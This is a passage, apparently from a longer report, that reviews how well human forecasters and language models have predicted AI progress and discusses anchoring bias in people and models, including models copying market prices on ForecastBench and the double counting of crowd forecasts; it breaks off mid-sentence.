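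The 2016 forecasts, which Alexander rated well in 2023, also look less accurate now. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and the 2022 group expected it in 2037. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026, which meets that milestone on any ordinary reading. The 2016 date was therefore about forty years too late. Alexander couldn't have counted this error, because AI had not yet reached the milestone in 2023.

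AI Impacts asked researchers about mathematics again in December 2024. Their median answer was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. ChatGPT had been out for two years when these researchers answered, so they had less reason than the 2022 group to be surprised by AI's progress.

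Other forecasters came closer on the same subject, although their questions differed:

- **LEAP's experts.** Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, a 60% forecast scores a respectable 0.16, but the panel allowed about fifteen years for something that took about one.
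- **The Metaculus crowd.** Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) shows a median of December 2035, with 26.5% of the probability before 2030. It had only 17 forecasters. The AI must also work independently and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so the question can stay open well after the problem falls.
- **Todd himself.** He gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls this "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

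Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

### One-year forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of a benchmark score a year ahead have a better record, at least when the forecasters expected fast progress to begin with. The newsletter AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the end of 2025. According to Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, which raised the best known score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, so some respondents had seen a large jump before they answered. The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

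| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
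| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The first two forecasts were almost exact, and respondents' forecast for software bugs was too high. Their forecasts of real-world effects were worse. Their median forecasts also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, so these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

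Half of the respondents expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They forecast higher benchmark scores for the following year than the other half did, but the two halves were about equally accurate.

The panelists of LEAP, the expert panel whose AGI dates appear earlier, were more sceptical than the AI Digest respondents. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' answers. More than six months before he answered, the typical AI Digest respondent had forecast 40% by the end of 2025. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

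AI also progressed faster than forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. AI reached 53% a year earlier than that.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. He also mistakenly treated a rise from 2% to 4% as more like a later rise from 10% to 12% than one from 10% to 20%, although the two doublings are equivalent if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale.

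### METR time horizons and Todd's review

LEAP's forecasts of METR time horizons, the length of the longest software tasks that AI can reliably complete, went out of date even faster. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

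According to Todd, most people expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. The panel's forecasts look slightly better in the Forecasting Research Institute's own figures, which show that the Mythos result had passed only the public's median and was still 18 minutes short of the experts' and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'. But more than seven months remained, and in October Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track. The question can't resolve until the year ends.

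In his October 2026 review, which covers about 18 months, he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. He suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. This is a rule of thumb, because he doesn't list the leaders' statements or score them one by one. Company leaders also make many vague predictions, and a reviewer can easily remember the ones that came true.

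Revenue, like benchmark scores, rose faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. LEAP's forecasts of AI use at work were closer. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

AI's capabilities and the amount people pay for it have grown faster than forecasters expected, but its effects on the wider economy have not. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and so far there hasn't been one.

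### *AI 2027* and FutureSearch's date

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains many numerical predictions, which its authors later graded. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd cites the project's later estimate of 70–90%. At 80%, the world would have made about 13.5 months of the scenario's progress in the 17 months from April 2025 to September 2026, leaving it three or four months behind.

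That is close for a scenario many readers found extreme, and its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. However, the authors are grading their own work, and the result depends on which measures they include and how they average them.

The AI 2027 forecasters should also have expected roughly this result, with progress running a little behind the scenario. Eli Lifland wrote in a reply to *Comments on AI 2027* that 2027 was roughly their modal year for a "superhuman coder", the single year they thought most likely. Their medians were later, ranging from 2028 to 2033, because a forecast like this has a long tail of late dates.

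The 2033 median came from people at FutureSearch, the company whose software made the forecasts for respiratory infections and an AI treaty described earlier. In its press release, FutureSearch (2025) credits its five forecasts for *AI 2027* to "leading academic forecasters and AI/ML experts". It separately advertises its software as an autonomous forecaster that made a net profit betting against people on geopolitical questions in 2024. The company's reasons for expecting slower progress include experiments that take weeks or months, laboratories that put consumer revenue first, and government intervention.

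Nobody appears to have scored FutureSearch's forecast, which is not a machine forecast. The superhuman coder has not arrived, and we can't tell whether the median of 2033 is too early or too late until it does or 2033 passes. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows that three of the other forecasters moved towards FutureSearch's later date during 2025 and that two of them moved back in early 2026, but these changes of opinion are not evidence of who was right.

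### Why so many errors point the same way

The dozens of apparently separate failures in Todd's list and the tournament's results largely reflect a single event, fast AI progress. One strong model can pass several benchmarks at once, and customers will also pay more for it. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld tend to rise with scores on the other three benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability.

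Suppose a forecaster gives a median score for each of ten benchmarks, so that AI has a 50% chance of beating each median. If the results are independent, the chance that AI beats all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that progress over the period is either fast or slow, with equal probability. In a fast period AI beats each median 90% of the time, and in a slow period 10% of the time. Each forecast taken alone still has a 50% chance of being too low, so the forecaster is calibrated. But the chance of ten errors in the same direction is now far higher:

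P(AI beats all ten) = 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 17%

A biased forecaster, by contrast, might set medians so low that AI beats each of them 90% of the time, whatever the period. The chance that this forecaster makes ten such errors is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If benchmark results were independent, ten errors would favour bias over calibration by more than 350 to 1. With linked results, the same errors favour bias by 2 to 1.

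Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the tournament's four AI results gives about 1 in 32,000, which would be very strong evidence against their forecasts if the results were independent. But if the same rapid progress that led to the olympiad gold would also have produced the other three results, the joint probability could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. In that case, the superforecasters made one poor forecast about the speed of AI progress rather than four separate ones.

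Adding more benchmarks from the same period barely helps to show whether forecasters are biased. Forecasts from more periods would help, but the human record covers only a few, and they overlap. The best evidence of a real bias is that some forecasters still underestimated the pace of progress after they had a chance to learn, as the researchers did in December 2024 and the LEAP panelists did in 2025. But the AI Digest respondents got several benchmarks nearly right in the same year of fast progress, so the bias is specific to particular groups.

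Linked errors also distort comparisons between forecasters. When progress is fast, the forecasters who gave the earliest dates score best even if their reasoning was bad, and sceptics would benefit in the same way if progress were slow. Anyone who now corrects for the recent errors by moving every forecast earlier is assuming that progress over the next few years will be as fast as it was over the last few.

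### Machine forecasts on AI questions in tournaments

Bots answer questions about AI and other topics in live forecasting tournaments, so these are the obvious place to look for AI models' track record on AI questions. However, Metaculus publishes no separate scores for artificial intelligence, technology, or computing and mathematics, which are three of the 17 categories in its spring 2026 season.

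Scores by category would show little anyway, because the Pros answered only 99 questions, or about six per category if split evenly. With six questions, the 95% interval for the difference between bots and Pros would be about plus or minus 15 points, four times as wide as with all 99. No question tested a forecast more than a few months ahead.

The study of Polymarket questions described earlier doesn't fill the gap, because it has no separate category for AI.

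Alexander cites figures that the forecaster Vasco Grilo collected on people's forecasts for 1,373 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the crowd's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts an event from how often it has happened before. The crowd beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the AI ones. Alexander describes the second margin as about half the first, but it is closer to 70%. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

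### Predicting benchmark scores

Two groups have asked language models to predict the scores of other AI systems. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) took 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers. They described each benchmark without naming it and asked models to guess the score on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5's guesses were off by about 15 points on average, compared with 21 to 23 points for guessing the overall average score every time.

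The study also compared models with seven doctoral students in the field, who made 20 predictions each. The students missed by 19.6 points on average, a little better than the 21.7 points from guessing the average. GPT-5 did better than the students on the same items. This is one of very few direct comparisons between models and people on a question about AI performance. But the predictions were about how hard a test is for a known system, and both systems were already old when the study came out.

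Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, tested the reverse problem. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the name of an AI system, a few public facts about it and some sample questions from a benchmark. Claude then estimated the share of questions the system would answer correctly. On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, its estimates explained between 50% and 89% of the true differences between systems. Shan and colleagues define this share as:

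K = 1 − Var(e) / (r × Var(a))

Here a is a system's true accuracy, e is the error of the estimate after subtracting the average error, and r corrects for the limited number of questions in each benchmark. Because the average error is subtracted, a model that placed every system 20 points too low could still get a perfect score. K therefore measures whether Claude puts systems in the right order with the right gaps between them. A milestone such as "90% on this benchmark" depends on a system's actual accuracy, which K does not measure.

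The larger problem is that all seven benchmarks, and all the systems, came out before Claude's training data ended in June 2026. On eight benchmarks released later, Claude put pairs of systems in the right order only 2 percentage points more often than a rule that always ranks the newer system higher (90% interval −1 to +6). An older model, GPT-4.1, did 21 points better than that rule for systems released before its training data ended and 4 points worse for later ones. Most of the skill seems to be useful knowledge of existing systems rather than an ability to predict how new ones will perform.

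Claude did somewhat better with new systems on an established set of benchmarks. For 44 systems released after its training data ended, it beat the release-date rule by 8 points. All of that gain came from comparing systems from Anthropic and OpenAI with those from other developers. Within either group, Claude did no better than the release-date rule.

Shan and colleagues also entered a competition in which the organisers kept the benchmarks hidden. Before any of a system's graded answers were revealed, predictions based on Claude's estimates had a Brier score of 0.199 over 39 cases, compared with 0.250 for always answering 50%. No people took part in any of these tests, and none of the tests covered release dates. There seems to be no scored record of models predicting release dates.

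### Predicting the results of AI experiments

Models have a longer record of predicting the results of individual experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had worked better. They used 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea came out after the base model's training data ended. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for finding papers chose correctly 77% of the time.

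Wen and colleagues report that ordinary models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than random guessing, but this probably understates their performance. The researchers asked about each pair of ideas twice, reversing the order, and marked inconsistent answers as wrong. Random guessing would score 25% under that rule, and untrained GPT-4.1 scored about 52%.

For a human comparison, five experts from a pool of 25 judged each of 45 pairs in their own specialities. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The gap is about one and a half standard errors if the two results are treated as separate samples, so it is only suggestive. Picking the best expert for each topic after the fact would have given 60% accuracy.

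The system also answered 21 of 33 pairs from unpublished projects correctly (63.6%), and it can't have read about those projects. Someone guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) repeated the exercise with a much smaller model. After training on about 10,600 pairs, the model chose the better idea in 77.1% of 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. The study had no human comparison. It shows that a small model can learn what tends to work, but because the main test pairs came from the same years as the training pairs, it gives little evidence of how well that knowledge would hold up in later years.

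*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) found that the newest models predicted numerical results fairly well without special training. Models proposed changes to existing machine-learning programs, and five models predicted the new score for each of 269 changes before seeing the result. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the outcomes, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. GPT-6 Astra got the direction right 76% of the time. Half of the proposals were meant to make the score worse, which may have made the direction easier to guess than in ordinary research, where every idea is meant to help.

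Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. They fitted a line for the prediction at each size of outcome, and its slope was only 0.61 for Claude and lower for the others. But any imperfect forecaster will tend to show a slope below 1 on that test, because the largest outcomes are partly luck. A test of calibration has to run the other way and ask how large the outcome was, on average, for each size of prediction. The slope of that line equals R² divided by the first slope:

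0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

The real changes were on average about 20% smaller than Claude predicted and about 32% smaller than GPT-6 Astra predicted. By this measure, the models overestimated the effects of the changes rather than underestimating them.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) covers more than 2,600 experiments in nine research settings. Giving a model the results of past experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual outcomes by 0.27. This could improve predictions more than switching to another model.

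Outside AI research, people seem to be better than models at judging what they can predict. *SciPredict* (2026) tested both on experiments in the natural sciences. Models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were.

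The table puts the main machine results on AI beside the human ones, where there are any.

| Source | What the model predicted | Number of items | Machine result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Benchmark scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 2,290 | Average error of about 15 points | 19.6 points on 140 predictions |
| Shan and colleagues | Which of two new systems scores higher | 44 systems | 8 points better than going by release date | None |
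| Wen and colleagues | Which of two research ideas works better | 1,585 pairs | 77% correct; 64.4% on 45 harder pairs | 48.9% on the same 45 pairs |
| Mule and colleagues | Which of two research ideas works better | 869 pairs | 77.1% correct | None |
| Bansal and colleagues | Effect of a change to a machine-learning program | 269 changes | Direction correct 82% of the time | None |

In these tests, the models predicted results that already existed or that a training run could soon produce, so there was no forecasting horizon in the usual sense. The researchers also fixed the system or the experiment in advance. Forecasting a milestone also requires estimating how quickly new systems will appear and how much better they will be, which is where the human forecasters went wrong.

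## Anchoring on earlier estimates

People who forecast AI milestones have usually seen someone else's estimate, such as a Metaculus median or a survey result. Language models are trained on many such figures and can look up newer ones. An anchor is an earlier estimate that a forecaster sees or remembers before answering. Taking it into account is often sensible. Anchoring is the mistake of staying closer to the anchor than the information in it justifies.

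### The wheel of fortune

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman reported the best-known demonstration of anchoring. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each quantity, they first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to pick a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. For the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 from the wheel and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

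Psychologists measure the strength of the effect with an anchoring index, the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by the gap between their anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. A number from a wheel contains no information about the United Nations, so any index above 0 reflects an error in the estimates.

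Forecasters can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave other students the same product starting from 1. The median answers were 2,250 and 512, respectively. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards too little.

The same habit could distort forecasts of milestones that require several things to go right. If a milestone takes seven steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is 48%. People tend to start from the 90% and stay too close to it, so they overestimate the chance of reaching the milestone. They underestimate it when one success is enough. If seven companies each have an independent 10% chance of reaching a milestone this year, there is a 52% chance that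 at least one will, but someone who starts from 10% will probably guess lower.

Tversky and Kahneman also thought anchoring makes people's ranges too narrow, because people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction. In most of the studies they reviewed, about 30% of true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 98% of them.

"Judgment under Uncertainty" also reports that the odds people give depend on how the question is asked. One group named values that they thought had 9-to-1 odds of being too high or too low. Another group saw those values and stated the odds themselves, and their median answer was only 3 to 1. Someone who names the year by which AGI is 10% likely may therefore give a higher probability when asked directly about that year. AI Impacts asked the researchers it surveyed both kinds of question.

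### How much weight an earlier estimate deserves

A market price or an expert survey contains real information, so a forecaster who moves towards it may be learning from it. Suppose the forecaster's own view is v, the anchor is a, and the forecast they report is r:

r = w × a + (1 − w) × v

Here w is the weight on the anchor, and w* is the weight that would make the reports most accurate over many questions. The forecaster is anchoring if w is greater than w*.

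If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight depends only on the size of the errors:

w* = σᵥ² / (σₐ² + σᵥ²)

If the crowd's dates are typically off by four years (σₐ) and the forecaster's own by eight (σᵥ), the best weight on the crowd's date, w*, is 64/80, or 80%, so it is sensible for the forecaster to move most of the way to the crowd's date. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they rarely are, because forecasters read the same news and each other's arguments. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, w* rises to 100%, and the forecaster would do best to repeat the crowd's date.

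The right weight for an earlier estimate depends on the forecaster as well as the source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same evidence could improve a model's answers on questions where the model had little prior knowledge and worsen them where it had a lot. A rule based only on the source's reliability was not the best policy for any of the nine models tested.

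Researchers can measure w, the weight a forecaster gives the anchor, by changing the anchor and seeing how far the answer moves. To measure w*, the weight that would make the forecast most accurate, they need outcomes, unless the anchor is random, in which case w* is 0. Alur and colleagues estimated w* for their AIA Forecaster by finding the mix of market price and machine forecast that best predicted outcomes. In heavily traded markets, the best mix gave the price about two-thirds of the weight. On ForecastBench questions, adding the price did not improve the system's forecasts, although leaked answers in that backtest may have made the price look less useful than it was.

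### Experiments on language models

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, repeated the classic anchoring experiment with 11 models. For 60 questions, such as how many fjords Norway has, they asked the models whether the answer was higher or lower than a stated figure, then asked for an estimate. For another 40, they put an irrelevant statement before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight. They usually asked each question 100 times, and counted it as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and fairly large.

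| Model | Anchoring index, stated figure | Questions anchored by a stated figure | Questions anchored by an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning mode | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

People usually have an index of 0.4 to 0.6, so the reasoning models did better than people. The index slightly overstates anchoring because Huang and colleagues ignored its sign, so a model that moved away from the anchor also counted as anchored. A stated figure may also contain information. If someone asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, it is reasonable to guess that the answer is in the thousands. On the slot-machine questions, which are a cleaner test, the larger models were much less affected than the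 smallest ones.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) compared random anchors with informative ones. For 50 factual questions, the anchor was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. Jhang attributed the same numbers to an unrelated random-number generator in some prompts and to a reliable reference source in others. Jhang calculated the index from logarithms so that questions about large and small quantities would count equally.

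When the numbers were supposedly random, the small model Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95. The high number was 2.25 times the low one, and the model's estimates after the high number were typically about 2.15 times its estimates after the low one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, meaning its estimates after the two numbers differed by about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indexes.

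Jhang left GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash out of the formal anchoring tests because they could already answer too many of the questions correctly. A model that has learned the answer to a question can ignore any number in the prompt. No model can have learned when AGI will arrive, so current models may not resist a random number in a question about it.

The results also vary with the model and the set-up. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found mostly positive anchoring effects in six open models, but the size of the effects differed substantially. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) uses 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment to illustrate how researchers' choices can lead to different conclusions. The versions combine nine models with different personas, questions, anchor distances, ways of presenting the anchor and rules for outliers.

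*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) comes closer to real forecasting. In this study, models forecast earnings per share from company filings, with or without seeing the consensus of professional analysts. Showing the consensus raised the share of forecasts inside the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it made the forecasts less accurate. The share that beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 percentage points.

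Under the formula for r, the mean squared error over many questions is lowest at w* and rises equally on either side of it. If forecasts are worse with the anchor (weight w) than without it (weight 0), w must be further from w* than 0 is, which means it is more than twice w*. So if the models' forecasts were a mix of this kind, they gave the consensus far too much weight. Alternatively, the models may have misread the consensus, or it may have distracted them from the filing.

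### Attempted remedies

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies for anchoring on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the models to think carefully slightly raised the share of anchored questions in both. Giving Llama useful background knowledge raised its share from 34.7% to 50.5%. Having the model first set a standard for its answer and then reason from it gave the best result, cutting Llama's share to 24.7%, but it left Qwen's share almost unchanged, at 40.8% compared with 40.0%.

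Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one and took their weighted mean. This cut Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. In a separate test, four models calculated probabilities from stated base rates and evidence. Asking for several weighted answers instead of one raised their average error from 5.1 to 10.5 percentage points. When the models worked through the arithmetic first, their average error was 0.8 points.

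When an anchor is informative, the aim is to use it well. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested models on prediction markets about which words company executives would say in earnings calls. Telling a model to treat the market's probability as a baseline to evaluate made its forecasts better calibrated, especially when that probability was in the middle range.

### Market prices on ForecastBench

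The largest body of evidence on anchoring in real forecasts comes from ForecastBench, the live benchmark described earlier. Each market question in its main competition includes the market price, which is usually about ten days old when forecasts are due. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several models copied this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price.

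*The copier line*, by a forum user called Dominus, measures how much seeing the price helps models forecast. The institute runs its baseline models on the same questions with and without the price, which gave Dominus 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs. Showing the price improved the score in 29 of the runs, by a median of 15.66 points on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions | Equivalent Brier score |
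|---|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Someone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did little better than answering 50% every time. When given the price, they still did worse than if they had copied it. The score for copying depends on the questions, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports a score of about 81.5 in its own sample. The paper also calls the price the most powerful single input for market questions.

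The baseline models probably gave the price too little weight rather than anchoring on it, the opposite of what the earnings study found. They relied on the price, but their changes made it worse. Copying the price means giving it a weight of 1, so a forecast that scores worse than copying must have a weight further from the best weight, w*, than 1 is. If w* is 0.9, for example, the model's weight must be below 0.8. This assumes that one weight roughly describes the model's behaviour.

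Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better. With so many tests, some entries would look good or bad by luck, so Dominus used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to scoring significantly better than the market, and each would have done so in a single test without the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

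This comparison slightly disadvantages the entrants, because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while they saw an older one. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries still scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

Dominus warns that a forecast can resemble the market price without having been copied from it. One anonymous entry among the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. Outside entrants don't publish their prompts, so it is unclear whether that system used the price it was given, looked up a newer one or reached similar forecasts independently. About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where good forecasters would nearly agree anyway.

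The superforecasters also saw the market price on all 90 of their market questions. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." But they seem to have improved on the price they saw. On the 57 questions that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the newer market price.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from a group that also develops forecasting systems, measures how much adding a model's forecast improves predictions based on the market price alone. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, adding a model's forecast typically raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%, with no sign that newer models added more. For superforecasters, the figure was nearly 10%. The human result comes from a single round with 23 people and 56 questions, so its size is very uncertain.

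The same study compared 46 pairs of model set-ups that differed only in whether the prompt contained the price. Including the price typically moved forecasts about eight percentage points closer to it and improved their scores. With or without the price in the prompt, the forecasts added almost no information beyond it, so including it did not suppress much independent information.

Most of these models did no research of their own. Copying an earlier estimate would discard more useful information if the system does its own research, as AIA Forecaster does. Its forecasts deserved about a third of the weight when averaged with prices in heavily traded markets.

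### Where anchors for AI dates come from

A model's forecast of the date of an AI milestone may depend on a figure in the prompt, on human forecasts it has read, or on its own previous answer.

Anchoring is easiest to test when the anchor is a figure in the prompt. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the date of AGI in many new conversations, mentioning 2032 as a random number in half of them and 2048 in the other half. If the median answers are 2034 and 2042, the anchoring index is the 8-year gap between the answers divided by the 16-year gap between the anchors, or 0.5.

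Davide and colleagues did not vary the 1% base rate in their prompt, although it could have affected the forecasts a lot. A model that started from 1% and gave a forecast of 12.25% multiplied the odds by about 14. If it had started from 5% and used the same multiplier, its forecast would have been 42%.

Published human forecasts are harder to keep out of a model's estimate because they are in its training data, and the model's written reasoning may not show where its date came from. Search adds newer forecasts. Good Judgment notes that in the *Financial Times* test of forecasts for the Federal Reserve's decisions, the AI system listed Polymarket and a tracker of futures prices as its starting points. That was reasonable for interest rates, where market prices have a good record, but no source of AGI dates has a comparable record.

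The order of search results can also affect an agent's answers. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents saw a page of results with one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Swapping their order changed nine models' results by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Some agents went wrong mainly when they never opened the correct document. An agent that finds the Metaculus crowd's forecast of 2033 first could therefore give an earlier date for AGI than one that first finds the LEAP experts' forecast of 2050.

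A model's previous forecast becomes an anchor when someone asks for an update in the same conversation or pastes the old forecast into a new prompt. Some evidence comes from models that grade other models' work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included information about an earlier score. For GPT-4.1, the difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The prompt also presented the task as a revision, so the earlier score was not the only cause.

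*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) followed three models over five turns as they built on their own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by about three percentage points, while that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, but the study used only 15 cases per model. Sanz-Guerrero (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, improved calibration by up to 26% by presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it.

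A model can also abandon its earlier answer too easily. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compares how a model reacts to advice with how it should react under Bayes' rule. When the model could not see its first answer and the advice contradicted it, its confidence changed 2.58 times as much as it should have. When the advice agreed, the change was only about 10% too large. Telling a model that experts disagree with its AGI date could therefore make it move the date further than their disagreement justifies.

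Starting a new conversation removes the previous answer, but it does nothing about the forecasts in the training data.

### Counting the crowd twice

Anchors cause a further problem when someone combines a machine forecast with the human forecast that influenced it. Suppose the crowd's date for a milestone is 2040 and a model's own view is 2030. The model has seen the crowd's date and gives it 70% of the weight, so it reports:

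0.7 × 2040 + 0.3 × 2030 = 2037

An analyst who then averages the model's 2037 with the crowd's 2040 to give people and machines equal weight gets 2038.5, but this counts the crowd's date twice, because it already has a 70% weight in the model's answer. The crowd's date gets a total weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 85%, and the model's own view gets only 15%. An equal average of the two original views would be 2035, which no ordinary average of 2037 and 2040 can produce because both are later.

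Using more models doesn't solve the problem if they all rely on the same crowd forecast. If five models each give the crowd's date 70% of the weight, and the analyst averages their answers with that date as a sixth forecast, the crowd's date gets 75% of the weight in the average.

Double counting also makes the forecasts look more independent than they are. The model's own estimate was ten years earlier than the crowd's, but the reported dates are only three years apart, so a reader could easily take the model's 2037 as confirmation of the crowd's 2040.

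The extra weight on the crowd sometimes helps. In *Forecasting Future Language*, forecasts that had already taken the market's probability into account improved further when combined with it. ForecastBench's baseline models would probably also have benefited from more weight on the market price. Whether 85% is too much depends on how accurate the crowd is, and human forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress since 2022. If the crowd's date is too late, counting it twice carries more of that error into the average.

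If the analyst knew the weight, they could recover the model's own view by rearranging the formula:

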